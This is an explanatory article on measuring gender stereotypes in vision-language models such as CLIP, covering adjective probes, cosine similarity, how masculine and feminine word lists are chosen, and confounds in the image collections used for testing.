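# Gender stereotypes in vision-language models: masculine and feminine adjectives matched to images of men and women

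## How a model matches a word to a picture of a person

Vision-language models process pictures and text together. Developers use them to find photographs that fit a typed description, to steer image generators and to answer questions about a picture. The models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures and captions on the web, which teach them the names of objects and also the character traits that people associate with men and women. Researchers look for those associations with an adjective probe, which compares how strongly a model matches a trait word, such as "heroic" or "caring", to pictures of men and to pictures of women.

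### Learning from captions

Many of these tests use CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that a researcher can compare directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* how they gathered 400 million pairs of a picture and its accompanying text from the internet, searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases. They did not filter or curate the pairs, and they acknowledge that CLIP learned many social biases as a result.

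CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces a vector, or embedding, of the same length: 512 numbers in the small version that many studies use, ViT-B/32. An embedding works like an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. The measure of how well a text matches a picture is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

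It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training uses batches of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. For each picture, the program computes the cosine with every caption in the batch and divides it by a small number called the temperature. It then takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives each caption a share, with the shares adding up to one. The loss for the picture is the negative logarithm of its own caption's share. It is close to zero when that share is close to one, and large when wrong captions have higher cosines. The program repeats the calculation for each caption against all the pictures, averages the two losses, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the average.

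Training works the same way whether or not a caption describes something visible. If the word "friendly" often appears beside smiling faces on web pages, the loss falls when the encoders place smiling faces nearer to "friendly", whether or not the people pictured are friendly. The text encoder accepts any text, so every word gets a score with every picture. As Radford and colleagues put it, "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result."

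Even the scores for invisible traits follow a pattern. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of 1,004 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, from hair color to trustworthiness. The more closely the human raters agreed on an attribute, the more closely the models' scores followed the ratings (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 in three families of models). Human-like scores for trustworthiness appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset, 2.32 billion image-text pairs. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is trustworthy, and these faces belonged to no real people, so the models were reproducing a shared human impression.

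### One adjective and one photograph

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on ViT-B/32 in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. One of the adjectives they used, "friendly", can illustrate the calculation.

The researcher first puts the adjective into a prompt template, a fixed sentence such as "a photo of a friendly person". The text encoder was trained on web captions, which are rarely a single word, so a sentence is closer to its training data. The encoder splits the sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, passes them through 12 layers, and outputs 512 numbers. The program scales the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a seven-by-seven grid of patches. The image encoder passes the patches through 12 layers and also outputs 512 numbers. The program then rescales both vectors to length one, multiplies them number by number,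 and adds up the products. The sum is the cosine similarity, which is around 0.23 for a face and a trait word.

Hausladen and colleagues repeated the step with four templates, to make the result less dependent on one wording, and with thousands of faces from three collections. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that differ in controlled ways, while FairFace and UTKFace contain photographs of real people. Averaged over flattering trait words of several kinds, the cosines were:

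| Collection | Pictures of men | Pictures of women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFace | 0.2348 | 0.2374 | −0.0026 |
| FairFace | 0.2307 | 0.2317 | −0.0010 |
| UTKFace | 0.2203 | 0.2245 | −0.0042 |

These averages mix words like "powerful" with words like "friendly", so they cannot reveal a stereotype. They do show the scale of adjective probes, where scores are a little above 0.2 and the average gaps between men and women are in the third decimal place.

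### Why only differences mean anything

CLIP's scores for pictures and texts occupy only a small part of the cosine scale, so 0.23 is a better match than it sounds on a scale that ends at 1. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*, and generally saw values between roughly 0 and 0.4 and never a negative one. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes an open training dataset whose makers used CLIP to discard web pictures that did not fit their text. They chose a cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples, so a pair can pass as a good match with an angle of about 73 degrees between picture and text.

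Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP places pictures in one region of its embedding space and texts in another, with a distance of 0.82 between the two centers. Each encoder confines its output to a narrow cone. The cones already point in different directions before training, when the encoders' settings are random, and training keeps them apart. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports the same distance for CLIP on a standard set of captioned photographs, and larger distances for two later models, Google's SigLIP (1.04) and SigLIP 2 (1.05).

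CLIP's loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in a batch multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the program computes the shares, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore determines how much better one match is than another, but not what a good match should score. The level also varies between models. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how CLIP filters training data, reports that the best-matching 30% of one large web collection scores above 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and above 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. A score of 0.26 would therefore be in the top 30% for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

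Small differences in cosine can still matter, because CLIP's temperature settled at 1/100 in training, so every cosine is multiplied by 100 before the exponentials are taken. If two pictures are matched against the same text and one scores 0.01 higher, its share is e, or about 2.7, times as large. The 0.0042 gap in UTKFace corresponds to a factor of about 1.5, and the 0.0010 gap in FairFace to about 1.1.

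Hausladen and colleagues found that pictures of Asian women score higher than those of other groups on the neutral sentence "a photo of a person", and pictures of Black men score lower. Some of the gap on "a photo of a friendly person" may therefore have nothing to do with friendliness, so they subtract each picture's score on the neutral sentence. They also found that the embeddings of opposite words lie close together, so a picture that scores high on "friendly" may well score high on "unfriendly" too. Wolfe and colleagues subtract the score on an opposite. For "outgoing" they chose "shy" over "not outgoing", because CLIP often fails to register a "not".

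### Labels that compete

CLIP's designers meant it mainly for zero-shot classification, which labels a picture with whichever of a list of texts matches it best, without further training. CLIP uses the same calculation as in training, with a list of labels in place of the captions. If a photograph has a cosine of 0.24 with "a photo of a caring person" and 0.23 with "a photo of a heroic person", "caring" gets a share of 73% and "heroic" gets 27%, so CLIP labels the photograph "caring". If "a photo of a cheerful person" is added to the list with a cosine of 0.25, "cheerful" gets 67%, while "caring" drops to 24% and "heroic" to 9%, although their cosines have not changed.

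Radford and colleagues showed how much the choice of labels can affect results with real faces. They had CLIP sort 10,000 FairFace images using labels for race and gender, along with crime-related labels such as "thief" and non-human ones such as "gorilla". CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine in a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Without the "child" label, 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women received a crime-related label, and that gap is also specific to the list of labels used. An adjective probe that uses raw cosines avoids this problem because the score for "caring" does not depend on which other words the researcher tries.

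An image search ranks pictures by their cosine similarity to the query, so a tiny difference can decide which face comes first. With a cut-off such as LAION-400M's 0.3, a tiny difference matters only for pairs that score close to it. Captioning researchers also use cosine similarity to grade machine-written captions, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion take their text embeddings from CLIP. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) cites many studies in which bias in the embeddings did not always carry over to such uses, as well as a counterargument that nobody can guarantee it will not.

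### Models that answer in words

Vision-language assistants are chat models that take a picture and a question and answer in words. Some contain CLIP's image encoder, but they don't show users a cosine similarity. An assistant can decline to answer, which an image-text model cannot do. Wolfe and colleagues report that Be My AI, an app for blind users built on OpenAI's GPT-4, temporarily stopped answering questions about pictures of people because of concern over what the model might say about the faces in them.

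Researchers therefore test assistants by asking them questions. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues built a set of more than 30 million images with questions about facts, perceptions, stereotypes and decisions. An assistant's answer depends on how the question is worded and what the assistant was trained to refuse, as well as on any association between the picture and a trait.

### Stereotypes, perceived gender and the standard of equality

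The psychology paper *Mapping gender stereotypes* adopts a definition of gender stereotypes as people's shared beliefs about the traits of women and men. Psychologists sort most of the content of these beliefs along two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency concerns reaching goals and includes assertiveness and competence. Communion concerns relationships and includes warmth and morality. *Self-compassion* summarizes the two as "getting ahead" and "getting along". The traditional stereotype is that men are more agentic and women more communal. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019) had 628 American raters describe men, women or themselves, and found that beliefs about communion persisted equally among male and female raters.

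Agency and communion each have flattering and unflattering words. Hausladen and colleagues use "powerful" and "confident" for high agency and "meek" and "powerless" for low agency. They use "sincere" and "friendly" for high communion and "dishonest" and "threatening" for low communion. Researchers take such words from psychological theories, ratings or large bodies of text.

Studies also need to sort the pictures, usually by perceived gender, which is the gender that an annotator, a search engine or a program assigns to the person shown. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled almost 200 million depictions of people this way. They had three models sort a sample into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear", then trained a classifier mostly on cases where all three agreed. Two people checked 648 images and found no men labeled as women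 or women labeled as men. But the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Perceived gender may also differ from the gender the person identifies with.

Most studies use two gender categories. Lee and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, and note that gender labels for pictures will reflect the annotators' biases unless the people shown state their own gender. These studies leave out people whom annotators would place in neither category, or count them in the wrong one.

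A probe needs a standard for calling a score biased, and usually the standard is that a word should match pictures of men and pictures of women equally well. Hausladen and colleagues say they do not measure bias against real frequencies. If "CEO" lies closer to pictures of men, they count that as gender bias, even though men lead more large American companies than women do.

The standard of equal scores resembles demographic parity, the rule that a decision should favor every group at the same rate. Lee and colleagues report a well-known objection that a model satisfying this rule cannot be as accurate as possible when the true outcome is strongly correlated with the group. One alternative is to compare only people who share the same true outcome, such as female and male chief executives. This works for occupations, which a researcher can look up. But there is no true answer on record for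 whether a stranger in a photograph is heroic or caring, so an adjective probe cannot make this comparison and equal scores remain the standard.

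## Choosing the masculine and feminine adjectives

An adjective probe can find stereotypes only in the words that researchers test. Researchers must also decide beforehand which words are masculine and which are feminine, since a better match between "gentle" and pictures of women suggests a stereotype only if people think of "gentle" as feminine. They have done this by asking people, running statistics on large bodies of text, and borrowing word lists from psychological theories, but these methods can classify the same word differently, as masculine in one case and feminine in another.

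### Asking people

The American psychologist Sandra Bem published one of the best-known lists in 1974. Her Sex Role Inventory has 20 masculine, 20 feminine and 20 neutral items. Students rated how desirable each trait was for a man or for a woman in American society, and Bem counted a trait as masculine if they found it significantly more desirable for a man. The masculine items include "ambitious" and "self-reliant", and the feminine items include "affectionate" and "gentle". The ratings measure approval, and people may well think that men are more stubborn than women without thinking that men ought to be.

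The psychologists John Williams and Deborah Best instead asked which traits people associate with each sex, using the Adjective Check List, a set of 300 adjectives for describing personality. Students in more than two dozen countries decided whether each word went more with men, more with women or equally with both. Later researchers can use these answers to place each word on a scale and choose how one-sided it must be to go on a list. The students broadly agreed across countries, though not on every word.

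Pollsters have put a similar question to representative samples. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combines 16 such polls of 30,093 US adults, taken between 1946 and 2018. Respondents said whether each trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. Eagly and colleagues sorted the traits into 13 communal ones (such as "affectionate" and "sensitive"), 17 agentic ones (such as "courageous" and "stubborn") and 10 that concern competence (such as "intelligent" and "logical").

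Their main measure leaves out respondents who see no difference. If 300 of 1,000 respondents say that "ambitious" is truer of women, 500 say men and 200 say both equally, the score for women is 37.5%, or 300 of the 800 who chose a side. A separate measure records the 20% who answered "equally", which helps anyone building a word list see which words hardly carry a stereotype. Text statistics have no equivalent of the "equally" answer, since almost every word lies at least slightly closer to one gender.

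### Counting words in news and books

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, worked with word embeddings, vectors that a program computes from text alone. Words that writers use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors of 20 words for men, such as "he", "father" and "nephew", and did the same with 20 words for women. They then compared an adjective's distance to the two averages:

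difference = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

In this formula, w is the adjective's vector, m is the average vector for men, and f is the average vector for women. An adjective counts as feminine if the result is positive and masculine if it is negative. "Submissive" counts as feminine if writers use it in the kinds of passages where they also write "she" and "daughter", even if readers don't think of the word as feminine.

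Garg and colleagues checked this measure against Williams and Best's ratings. They used 230 of the 300 adjectives because the other 70 were too rare in their historical texts. The agreement was statistically significant but weak, with an r² of 0.086 in one comparison and 0.127 in another, meaning that the ratings and the word vectors shared roughly a tenth of their variation. The measure matched the actual share of women in each occupation much more closely, with an r² of 0.46.

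Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, counted only adjectives that writers attach directly to a male or female noun, as in "brave king". They took 37 million such pairs from 3.5 million digitized books. Male nouns occur about twice as often as female ones in these books (62.7 million times against 30.2 million), so raw counts would make most adjectives look masculine. The remedy is to compare rates. In its simplest version, the score is the pointwise mutual information of an adjective and a gender:

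PMI(adjective, gender) = log [ p(adjective | gender) / p(adjective) ]

If "gentle" makes up 2 in 1,000 of the adjectives attached to female nouns but 1 in 1,000 of all adjectives, its score for women is log 2, or about 0.69. A word that writers use at the same rate for everyone scores 0. The full model also accounts for the particular noun and uses a dictionary of word sentiment to separate flattering, unflattering and neutral uses.

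The flattering words include "brave", "rational" and "loyal" for men and "pretty", "charming" and "gentle" for women. The unflattering words include "violent" and "stupid" for men and "hysterical" and "sullen" for women. Some words on the lists are not traits, such as "German", "Bavarian" and "Merovingian", which are among the top neutral words for men, presumably because so many of the books are about kings and wars.

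Hoyle and colleagues also compared their scores with human judgments. The rank correlation was 0.59 for 63 adjectives from a 1975 study that labeled each word masculine or feminine, but only 0.33 for the 300 adjectives of Williams and Best. When they reduced those 300 ratings to two categories, the scores matched the ratings for 64% of the words. One mismatch was "effeminate," which raters consider highly feminine but which describes only men in the books. Writers tend to mention what strikes them as unusual, so a word that describes an exception can be scored as the wrong gender.

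### Personality words and theories about groups

Heiko Motschenbacher and Eka Roivainen published a longer list in 2020, as part of a study of personality adjectives and gender in language. It has 308 adjectives based on the Big Five, five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, used the list to test CLIP without first classifying any word as masculine or feminine. CLIP picked a label for each photograph, such as "knowledgeable" or "modest". The researchers then used WEAT, a test that compares how close two sets of items lie to two sets of attributes, to see whether the labels were nearer to words like "he" or words like "she" in CLIP's text embeddings. They therefore didn't have to classify the 308 adjectives themselves, but which labels count as masculine depends on CLIP's text encoder, and the test can't detect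 whether the encoder places a word differently from how people would.

Hausladen and colleagues, whose test of "friendly" served as an example earlier, took their words from two theories about how people judge social groups. The Stereotype Content Model has two dimensions, warmth and competence. The ABC model has three: agency, which includes social and economic success, beliefs, which run from progressive to conservative, and communion. These are the words that Hausladen and colleagues used for each:

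| Theory | Dimension | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype Content Model | Warmth | warm, trustworthy, friendly, honest, likeable, sincere |
| | Competence | competent, intelligent, skilled, efficient, assertive, confident |
| ABC model | High agency | powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident, competitive |
| | Low agency | powerless, low-status, dominated, poor, meek, passive |
| | Progressive beliefs | science-oriented, alternative, liberal, modern |
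| | Conservative beliefs | religious, conventional, conservative, traditional |
| | High communion | trustworthy, sincere, friendly, benevolent, likable, altruistic |
| | Low communion | untrustworthy, dishonest, unfriendly, threatening, unpleasant, egoistic |

Both theories apply to any group, from nationalities to professions. Classifying a word from the table as masculine or feminine therefore requires a further claim, that people see men as more agentic and women as more communal. The polls support that claim, but not a similar one about competence. Most Americans now see the sexes as equally competent, and those who see a difference tend to favor women. "Intelligent" and "skilled" are therefore poor choices for a list of masculine words. "Assertive" and "confident", in the same row of the table, are better choices because they describe agency, which people still associate more with men.

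### Ten words from a news archive

In *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) used a much shorter, flawed list to test CLIP on pictures of men and women from nine world regions. Their masculine adjectives were "honorable", "dissolute", "arrogant", "heroic" and "boyish", and their feminine ones were "romantic", "submissive", "elegant", "caring" and "delicate".

The words come from Garg and colleagues, whose appendix contains the parent list of about 420 adjectives, most of them from a 1987 list called *638 Primary Personality Traits*. Some rarely describe a person ("providential", "regimental"), and one, "knowledge", isn't an adjective. Garg and colleagues ranked the words with vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News text and printed the ten at each end:

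- **Closest to men:** honorable, ascetic, amiable, dissolute, arrogant, erratic, heroic, boyish, fanatical, aimless.
- **Closest to women:** maternal, romantic, submissive, hysterical, elegant, caring, delicate, superficial, neurotic, attractive.

Mandal and colleagues then drew five words at random from each group. Of these ten, only "arrogant" and "submissive" are among the 230 adjectives with ratings from Williams and Best, and the US polls covered "romantic" and "arrogant". For the other seven, the label "masculine" or "feminine" is based only on the news archive.

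Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word, because word embeddings are noisy. Their own results support this. They repeated the ranking with vectors trained on books and other historical texts, separately for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Of the ten words, only "honorable", "caring" and "delicate" ranked in the top ten for their gender in any decade. "Masculine" was among the ten adjectives closest to women in the 1980s.

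The ten words also differ in ways unrelated to gender. The table below classifies them by these differences, and several entries are matters of judgment. The frequency column shows which third of the parent list contains each word, since the list appears to run from the rarest words to the most common.

| Word | Valence | Visible in a photograph | Frequency | Names a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
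| **Masculine** | | | | |
| honorable | flattering | no | middle | no |
| dissolute | unflattering | hardly | rare | no |
| arrogant | unflattering | partly (expression) | rare | no |
| heroic | flattering | partly (uniform, pose) | middle | no |
| boyish | mixed | yes | rare | yes |
| **Feminine** | | | | |
| romantic | flattering | partly (setting) | common | no |
| submissive | unflattering | partly (posture) | rare | no |
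| elegant | flattering | yes | middle | no |
| caring | flattering | partly (holding a child) | middle | no |
| delicate | mixed | yes | common | no |

### When flattery passes for gender

The feminine side has three flattering words and one unflattering one, while the masculine side has two of each. That is enough to produce a false result. Imagine a model with no notion of masculine or feminine traits, but with a general habit of matching flattering words better with women and unflattering words better with men, by 0.004 in each case. This is about the size of the gap in favor of women that Hausladen and colleagues found for flattering words in the UTKFace photographs. Suppose too that the model treats mixed words evenly. Each word's similarity to pictures of men, minus its similarity to pictures of women, is then −0.004 if the word is flattering, +0.004 if it is unflattering and 0 if it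 is mixed. In the order of the table, the averages are:

masculine: (−0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 − 0.004 + 0) / 5 = 0

feminine: (−0.004 + 0.004 − 0.004 − 0.004 + 0) / 5 = −0.0016

The average for the masculine adjectives is 0.0016 higher than the average for the feminine ones. A researcher would read this difference as a gender stereotype, although the model's scores depend only on how flattering the adjectives are.

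A different random draw could have made the error larger or turned it around. There are 252 ways to pick five words from ten, and so 63,504 possible pairs of lists. Here is the same imaginary model with two of the most lopsided pairs, counting "ascetic" and "maternal" as mixed:

| Masculine words | Feminine words | Masculine average | Feminine average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dissolute, arrogant, erratic, fanatical, aimless | romantic, elegant, caring, attractive, maternal | +0.0040 | −0.0032 | +0.0072 |
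| honorable, amiable, heroic, ascetic, boyish | submissive, hysterical, superficial, neurotic, delicate | −0.0024 | +0.0032 | −0.0056 |

The model looks strongly stereotyped with the first pair and seems to reverse the stereotype with the second. Draws this extreme are unlikely, but milder imbalance is normal. If five of the ten words for men and four of the ten for women are unflattering, the two sides have different numbers of unflattering words in 69% of all possible draws.

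A researcher can avoid the problem by balancing valence on each side. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) describes a test that does this with 24 adjectives from Hoyle and colleagues, six flattering and six unflattering on each side. The masculine words include "brave" and "brutal", and the feminine words include "gentle" and "haughty". The imaginary model would score zero on such a list. The design was also useful with real assistants, which tended to give unflattering words to men, even words that the books attach to women.

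The language itself does not force a list of adjectives to be more flattering to one gender than the other. Hoyle and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the overall share of flattering or unflattering adjectives.

### Visible words and words that name a gender

A photograph can show elegant clothes, such as an evening dress, but it can't show that someone is honorable. If more of the women than the men in a collection wear formal clothes, a model may match "elegant" with the women because it recognizes the clothes. The score would then reflect what is in the photographs and be little evidence of a belief that women are elegant by nature.

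Lists from text statistics are especially prone to this on the feminine side. Hoyle and colleagues found that flattering adjectives for women describe the body significantly more often than those for men. The 24-word list for the assistant test excludes adjectives about physical appearance, even though these were strongly feminine in the books. But describing women by their looks is itself a stereotype, and a list without such words can't be used to detect it. Researchers who want to study that stereotype would do better to put appearance words in a separate list.

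"Boyish" has a different flaw. It means "like a boy", so matching it better with men shows only that a model has learned the word's meaning. Suppose a model matches "boyish" 0.02 better with men and matches the other nine words equally with men and women. The masculine average is then 0.02 / 5 = 0.004 and the feminine average is 0, so this one word produces a difference more than twice as large as the one from flattery.

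Many lists contain such words. Bem's list and Williams and Best's list both include "masculine" and "feminine", and "feminine" is also one of the 308 personality adjectives. The parent list of Garg and colleagues has "masculine", "manly", "boyish" and "paternal", but only "maternal" for women. The direction of the errors these words cause is also unpredictable, as with "effeminate" in the books and "masculine" in the 1980s.

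### Reusing other people's words

Computer scientists call the words that define a concept in such a test "seeds". Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seeds from 18 widely cited papers on bias in text and looked for their origins. Seven of the papers had reused words from earlier research on bias, seven had extracted words from a body of text, and six had borrowed from the social sciences, with some papers using more than one method. The reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. Reused words may be rarer or have other meanings in the new material, and Antoniak and Mimno argue that researchers who borrow seeds must still examine and validate them.

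Antoniak and Mimno used word embeddings to show how much the choice of words can affect results. They took several published sets of words for women, such as "woman", "girl" and "mother" in one and "lady", "nun" and "heroine" in another, and measured how close each set lay to a set of unpleasant words. In embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, the results were similar for all the sets. In embeddings trained on reviews of history books and biographies, they varied widely, which a researcher using only one set would not have noticed. Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in a pretrained Google News model.

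They also measured whether two word sets meant to be opposites really are. They computed a direction in the embedding space from the two sets, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and calculated the distance between the sets' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. "Sister", "mother" and "aunt" against "brother", "father" and "uncle" scored 0.909. A set containing "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" against one containing "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" scored only 0.375, although both pairs of sets are supposed to capture the contrast between women and men.

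These experiments used text models, not CLIP, but the problem of reuse is the same. The ten adjectives went from a trait list to a news archive to a test with photographs, and each step took them further from people's opinions about men and women. Word frequency adds to the uncertainty, because earlier research cited by Antoniak and Mimno shows that the frequency of seed words can affect a bias score. Three of the five masculine words are in the rarest third of the parent list, compared with one of the five feminine words. CLIP's training data probably contains few captions with "dissolute", so its embedding of that word may be less reliable than that of "romantic".

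### Lists grow old, and they come from somewhere

Stereotypes change, so a list of adjectives can become outdated within a generation. In the US polls, women's perceived advantage in communion grew between 1946 and 2018, men's perceived advantage in agency stayed the same, and more people came to see the sexes as equally competent. Eagly and colleagues attribute this pattern to the roles in which people see men and women. Many more women now have degrees and jobs, which should make women look more competent. But women still do most of the housework and often work in jobs that call for social skills, and men still hold more positions of authority.

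Garg and colleagues found a similar shift in print. Adjectives about intelligence had been strongly associated with men but became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while those about physical appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "dreamy" in the 1910s, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in the 1990s. "Hysterical" was among the top five in the 1920s and had dropped out of the top hundred by the 1990s, but it is in the top ten of the Google News list. The two results come from different kinds of text, so there may be no single correct list even for roughly the same period.

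Hoyle and colleagues pooled their books across all years, so their adjectives include words such as "chaste", "gallant" and "chivalrous". CLIP was trained on recent web pages. If it fails to connect "gallant" with men, the most likely reason is that people no longer use the word much, so the failure would not show that the model is free of stereotypes.

The right choice of adjectives depends on place as much as on time. Mandal and colleagues used the same ten English words for pictures from South Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and everywhere else. This is a fair test of whether CLIP applies an English-language stereotype to people in pictures from those regions, but it can't show whether CLIP has learned what people there believe about men and women. That would require words rated by local people. The studies by Williams and Best are a possible starting point, though they are several decades old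 and their raters were students.

### The sentence around the word

The prompt template can change how CLIP interprets an adjective. Mandal and colleagues put "An image of" before every keyword. This works for their occupations, but with adjectives it produces phrases like "An image of heroic", where the adjective has no noun to describe. On the web, "romantic" often describes dinners, "delicate" flowers and "elegant" dresses, and nothing in the phrase indicates that the adjective refers to a person's character.

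Hausladen and colleagues include the noun "person" in all four of their templates: "A photo of a … person", "A … person", "This is a … person" and "Cropped face photo of a … person". The last suits the close-up faces in their collections. Removing the adjective leaves "a photo of a person", the neutral sentence whose score they subtract. The template that Mandal and colleagues used has no comparable baseline, because removing the adjective leaves only the fragment "An image of".

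Gaps between scores for men and women are often in the third decimal place, so changing the template could matter as much as changing the words. Scores from studies with different templates aren't directly comparable, even if the adjectives are identical. The wording of questions can similarly affect tests of assistants, so the test with the 24 adjectives allowed for 648 combinations of question, answer order and instruction to keep any single wording from deciding the result.

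### What a sound list needs

Choosing the adjectives first requires evidence that people hold the stereotype. The best evidence is ratings from the population and period being studied, where raters can answer that an adjective applies "equally" to men and women. Text statistics are good for finding candidate adjectives, but their 64% agreement with human ratings is too low for them to replace raters.

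The masculine and feminine lists then need the same number of flattering and unflattering words, of similar frequency. Both lists should exclude words that name a gender, and words for visible things should go in a separate list. Each sentence template should contain a noun such as "person", and the test should use more than one template.

A longer list also helps. With five words per side, a single odd one like "boyish" makes up a fifth of its side's average and can decide the outcome, but with twelve it makes up only a twelfth. Researchers should finalize the list before they see any scores, publish the result for every word, and repeat the calculation with a second list or with words left out. If the difference between the masculine and feminine words changes sign when one adjective is removed, it isn't evidence of a stereotype.

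The 24 adjectives in the assistant test come closest to this among the lists described here. They are balanced and contain no words about looks. But their division into masculine and feminine comes from old books, with "chaste" as a feminine trait. Asking a few hundred people to rate the 24 words would be a cheap way to find out which ones people still see as masculine or feminine.

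## Choosing the pictures, and what besides gender moves the score

Even with a well-chosen list of adjectives, a probe can give a false result if the pictures of men and women differ in more than gender. Suppose that a smile raises a picture's cosine with "friendly" by 0.01, and that 70% of the women are smiling but only 50% of the men. The women's average is then 0.002 higher, even if the model gives smiling men and smiling women the same scores. That is twice the average gap that Hausladen and colleagues found in the FairFace photographs.

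The same reasoning applies to any feature of a picture, such as a kitchen in the background:

s(g) = Σ p(b | g) · s(g, b)

Here s(g) is the average score for pictures of gender g, p(b | g) is the share of those pictures in which the feature has value b, such as "smiling" or "not smiling", and s(g, b) is the average score for pictures of gender g with value b. The sum runs over all values of b. The shares depend only on the collection, so the same model can show a different gender gap on a different collection. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, use an equation of this form to explain how a collection can distort a bias score.

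### Where the pictures come from

The simplest source of pictures is a web search for "man" and "woman", which Mandal and colleagues used for their test with ten adjectives. Each picture's gender label comes from the search term that returned it. The researcher cannot control clothing, pose or setting. The search engine may also favor pictures that fit common ideas of how a woman looks, and CLIP learned from the same kind of web pages.

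Other researchers use collections of photographs with gender labels. COCO is a popular one, with 118,287 everyday scenes in its training set and five human-written captions for each. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) used the captions to label a picture "female" if they contained feminine words and no masculine ones, and "male" in the opposite case. They labeled 25.8% of the pictures male and 9.9% female, and left 64.2% unlabeled.

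The scenes in COCO differ by gender too. Smith and colleagues sorted the captions into 20 topics and found that men were overrepresented in sports scenes and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. Hirota and colleagues measured such differences in four labeled collections. They took equal numbers of men and women and trained programs to guess the gender from one kind of information: a list of the objects in the picture, the background with the person blacked out, the colors of a tiny eight-by-eight version, or its brightness. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

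| Collection | Objects | Background | Color | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

Collections of cropped faces, such as FairFace and UTKFace, leave out most of the scene. Their labels cover gender, race and age, but not expression, lighting or head angle, so a researcher can't easily check whether the women smile more than the men.

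Researchers can also generate faces or edit photographs, which gives them more control. The main sources compare as follows:

| Source | What decides the gender | What else may differ between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | The search engine | Clothing, pose, expression, setting, type of photograph |
| Labeled scenes (COCO) | Annotators or captions | Objects, background, color, clothing, expression |
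| Cropped faces (FairFace, UTKFace) | Labels in the collection | Expression, lighting, pose, hair, make-up |
| Synthetic faces (CausalFace) | The generator's settings, with human checks | Hair, beards, slight differences in brightness |
| Edited pairs | The editing instruction, often with a check by CLIP | Whatever the editing program adds |

### Faces that differ in one feature

Hausladen and colleagues used CausalFace for their main experiment because its makers could change one feature of a face at a time. The makers used a generative adversarial network, a type of program that learns to produce realistic images. They drew 100 random starting points, called seeds, and from each seed generated six people who look as similar as possible apart from race and gender: an Asian, a Black and a White man, and an Asian, a Black and a White woman. They then made nine more versions of each person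 for age, nine for expression (from a frown to a smile), seven for lighting and four for head direction. With the original, that makes 30 pictures per person and 100 × 6 × 30 = 18,000 in total. Human annotators gave nine ratings per feature for each picture to check that each change had worked and had not altered anything else.

Hausladen and colleagues drew pairs of pictures that differed in only one feature and measured the difference between their trait scores in CLIP ViT-B/32, after subtracting each picture's score on a neutral sentence. They did this 1,000 times for each of the eight groups of trait words from the two psychological theories. Using a face generated from a different seed, with the same race and gender, changed the scores most. Smiling changed them more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The ranking depends partly on how much the pictures' makers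 varied each feature, but it shows that features without labels in FairFace and UTKFace can affect scores as much as labeled ones.

Hausladen and colleagues conclude that a smile changes which traits CLIP matches with a face, while lighting and pose affect how easily CLIP can process the face. As a face changed from a frown to a smile, its scores for flattering and unflattering agency words moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.99. For communion words the correlation was −0.54. When lighting or head direction changed, the scores for flattering and unflattering words rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 for agency and communion. All the trait scores were highest for evenly lit faces and lowest for faces lit from below.

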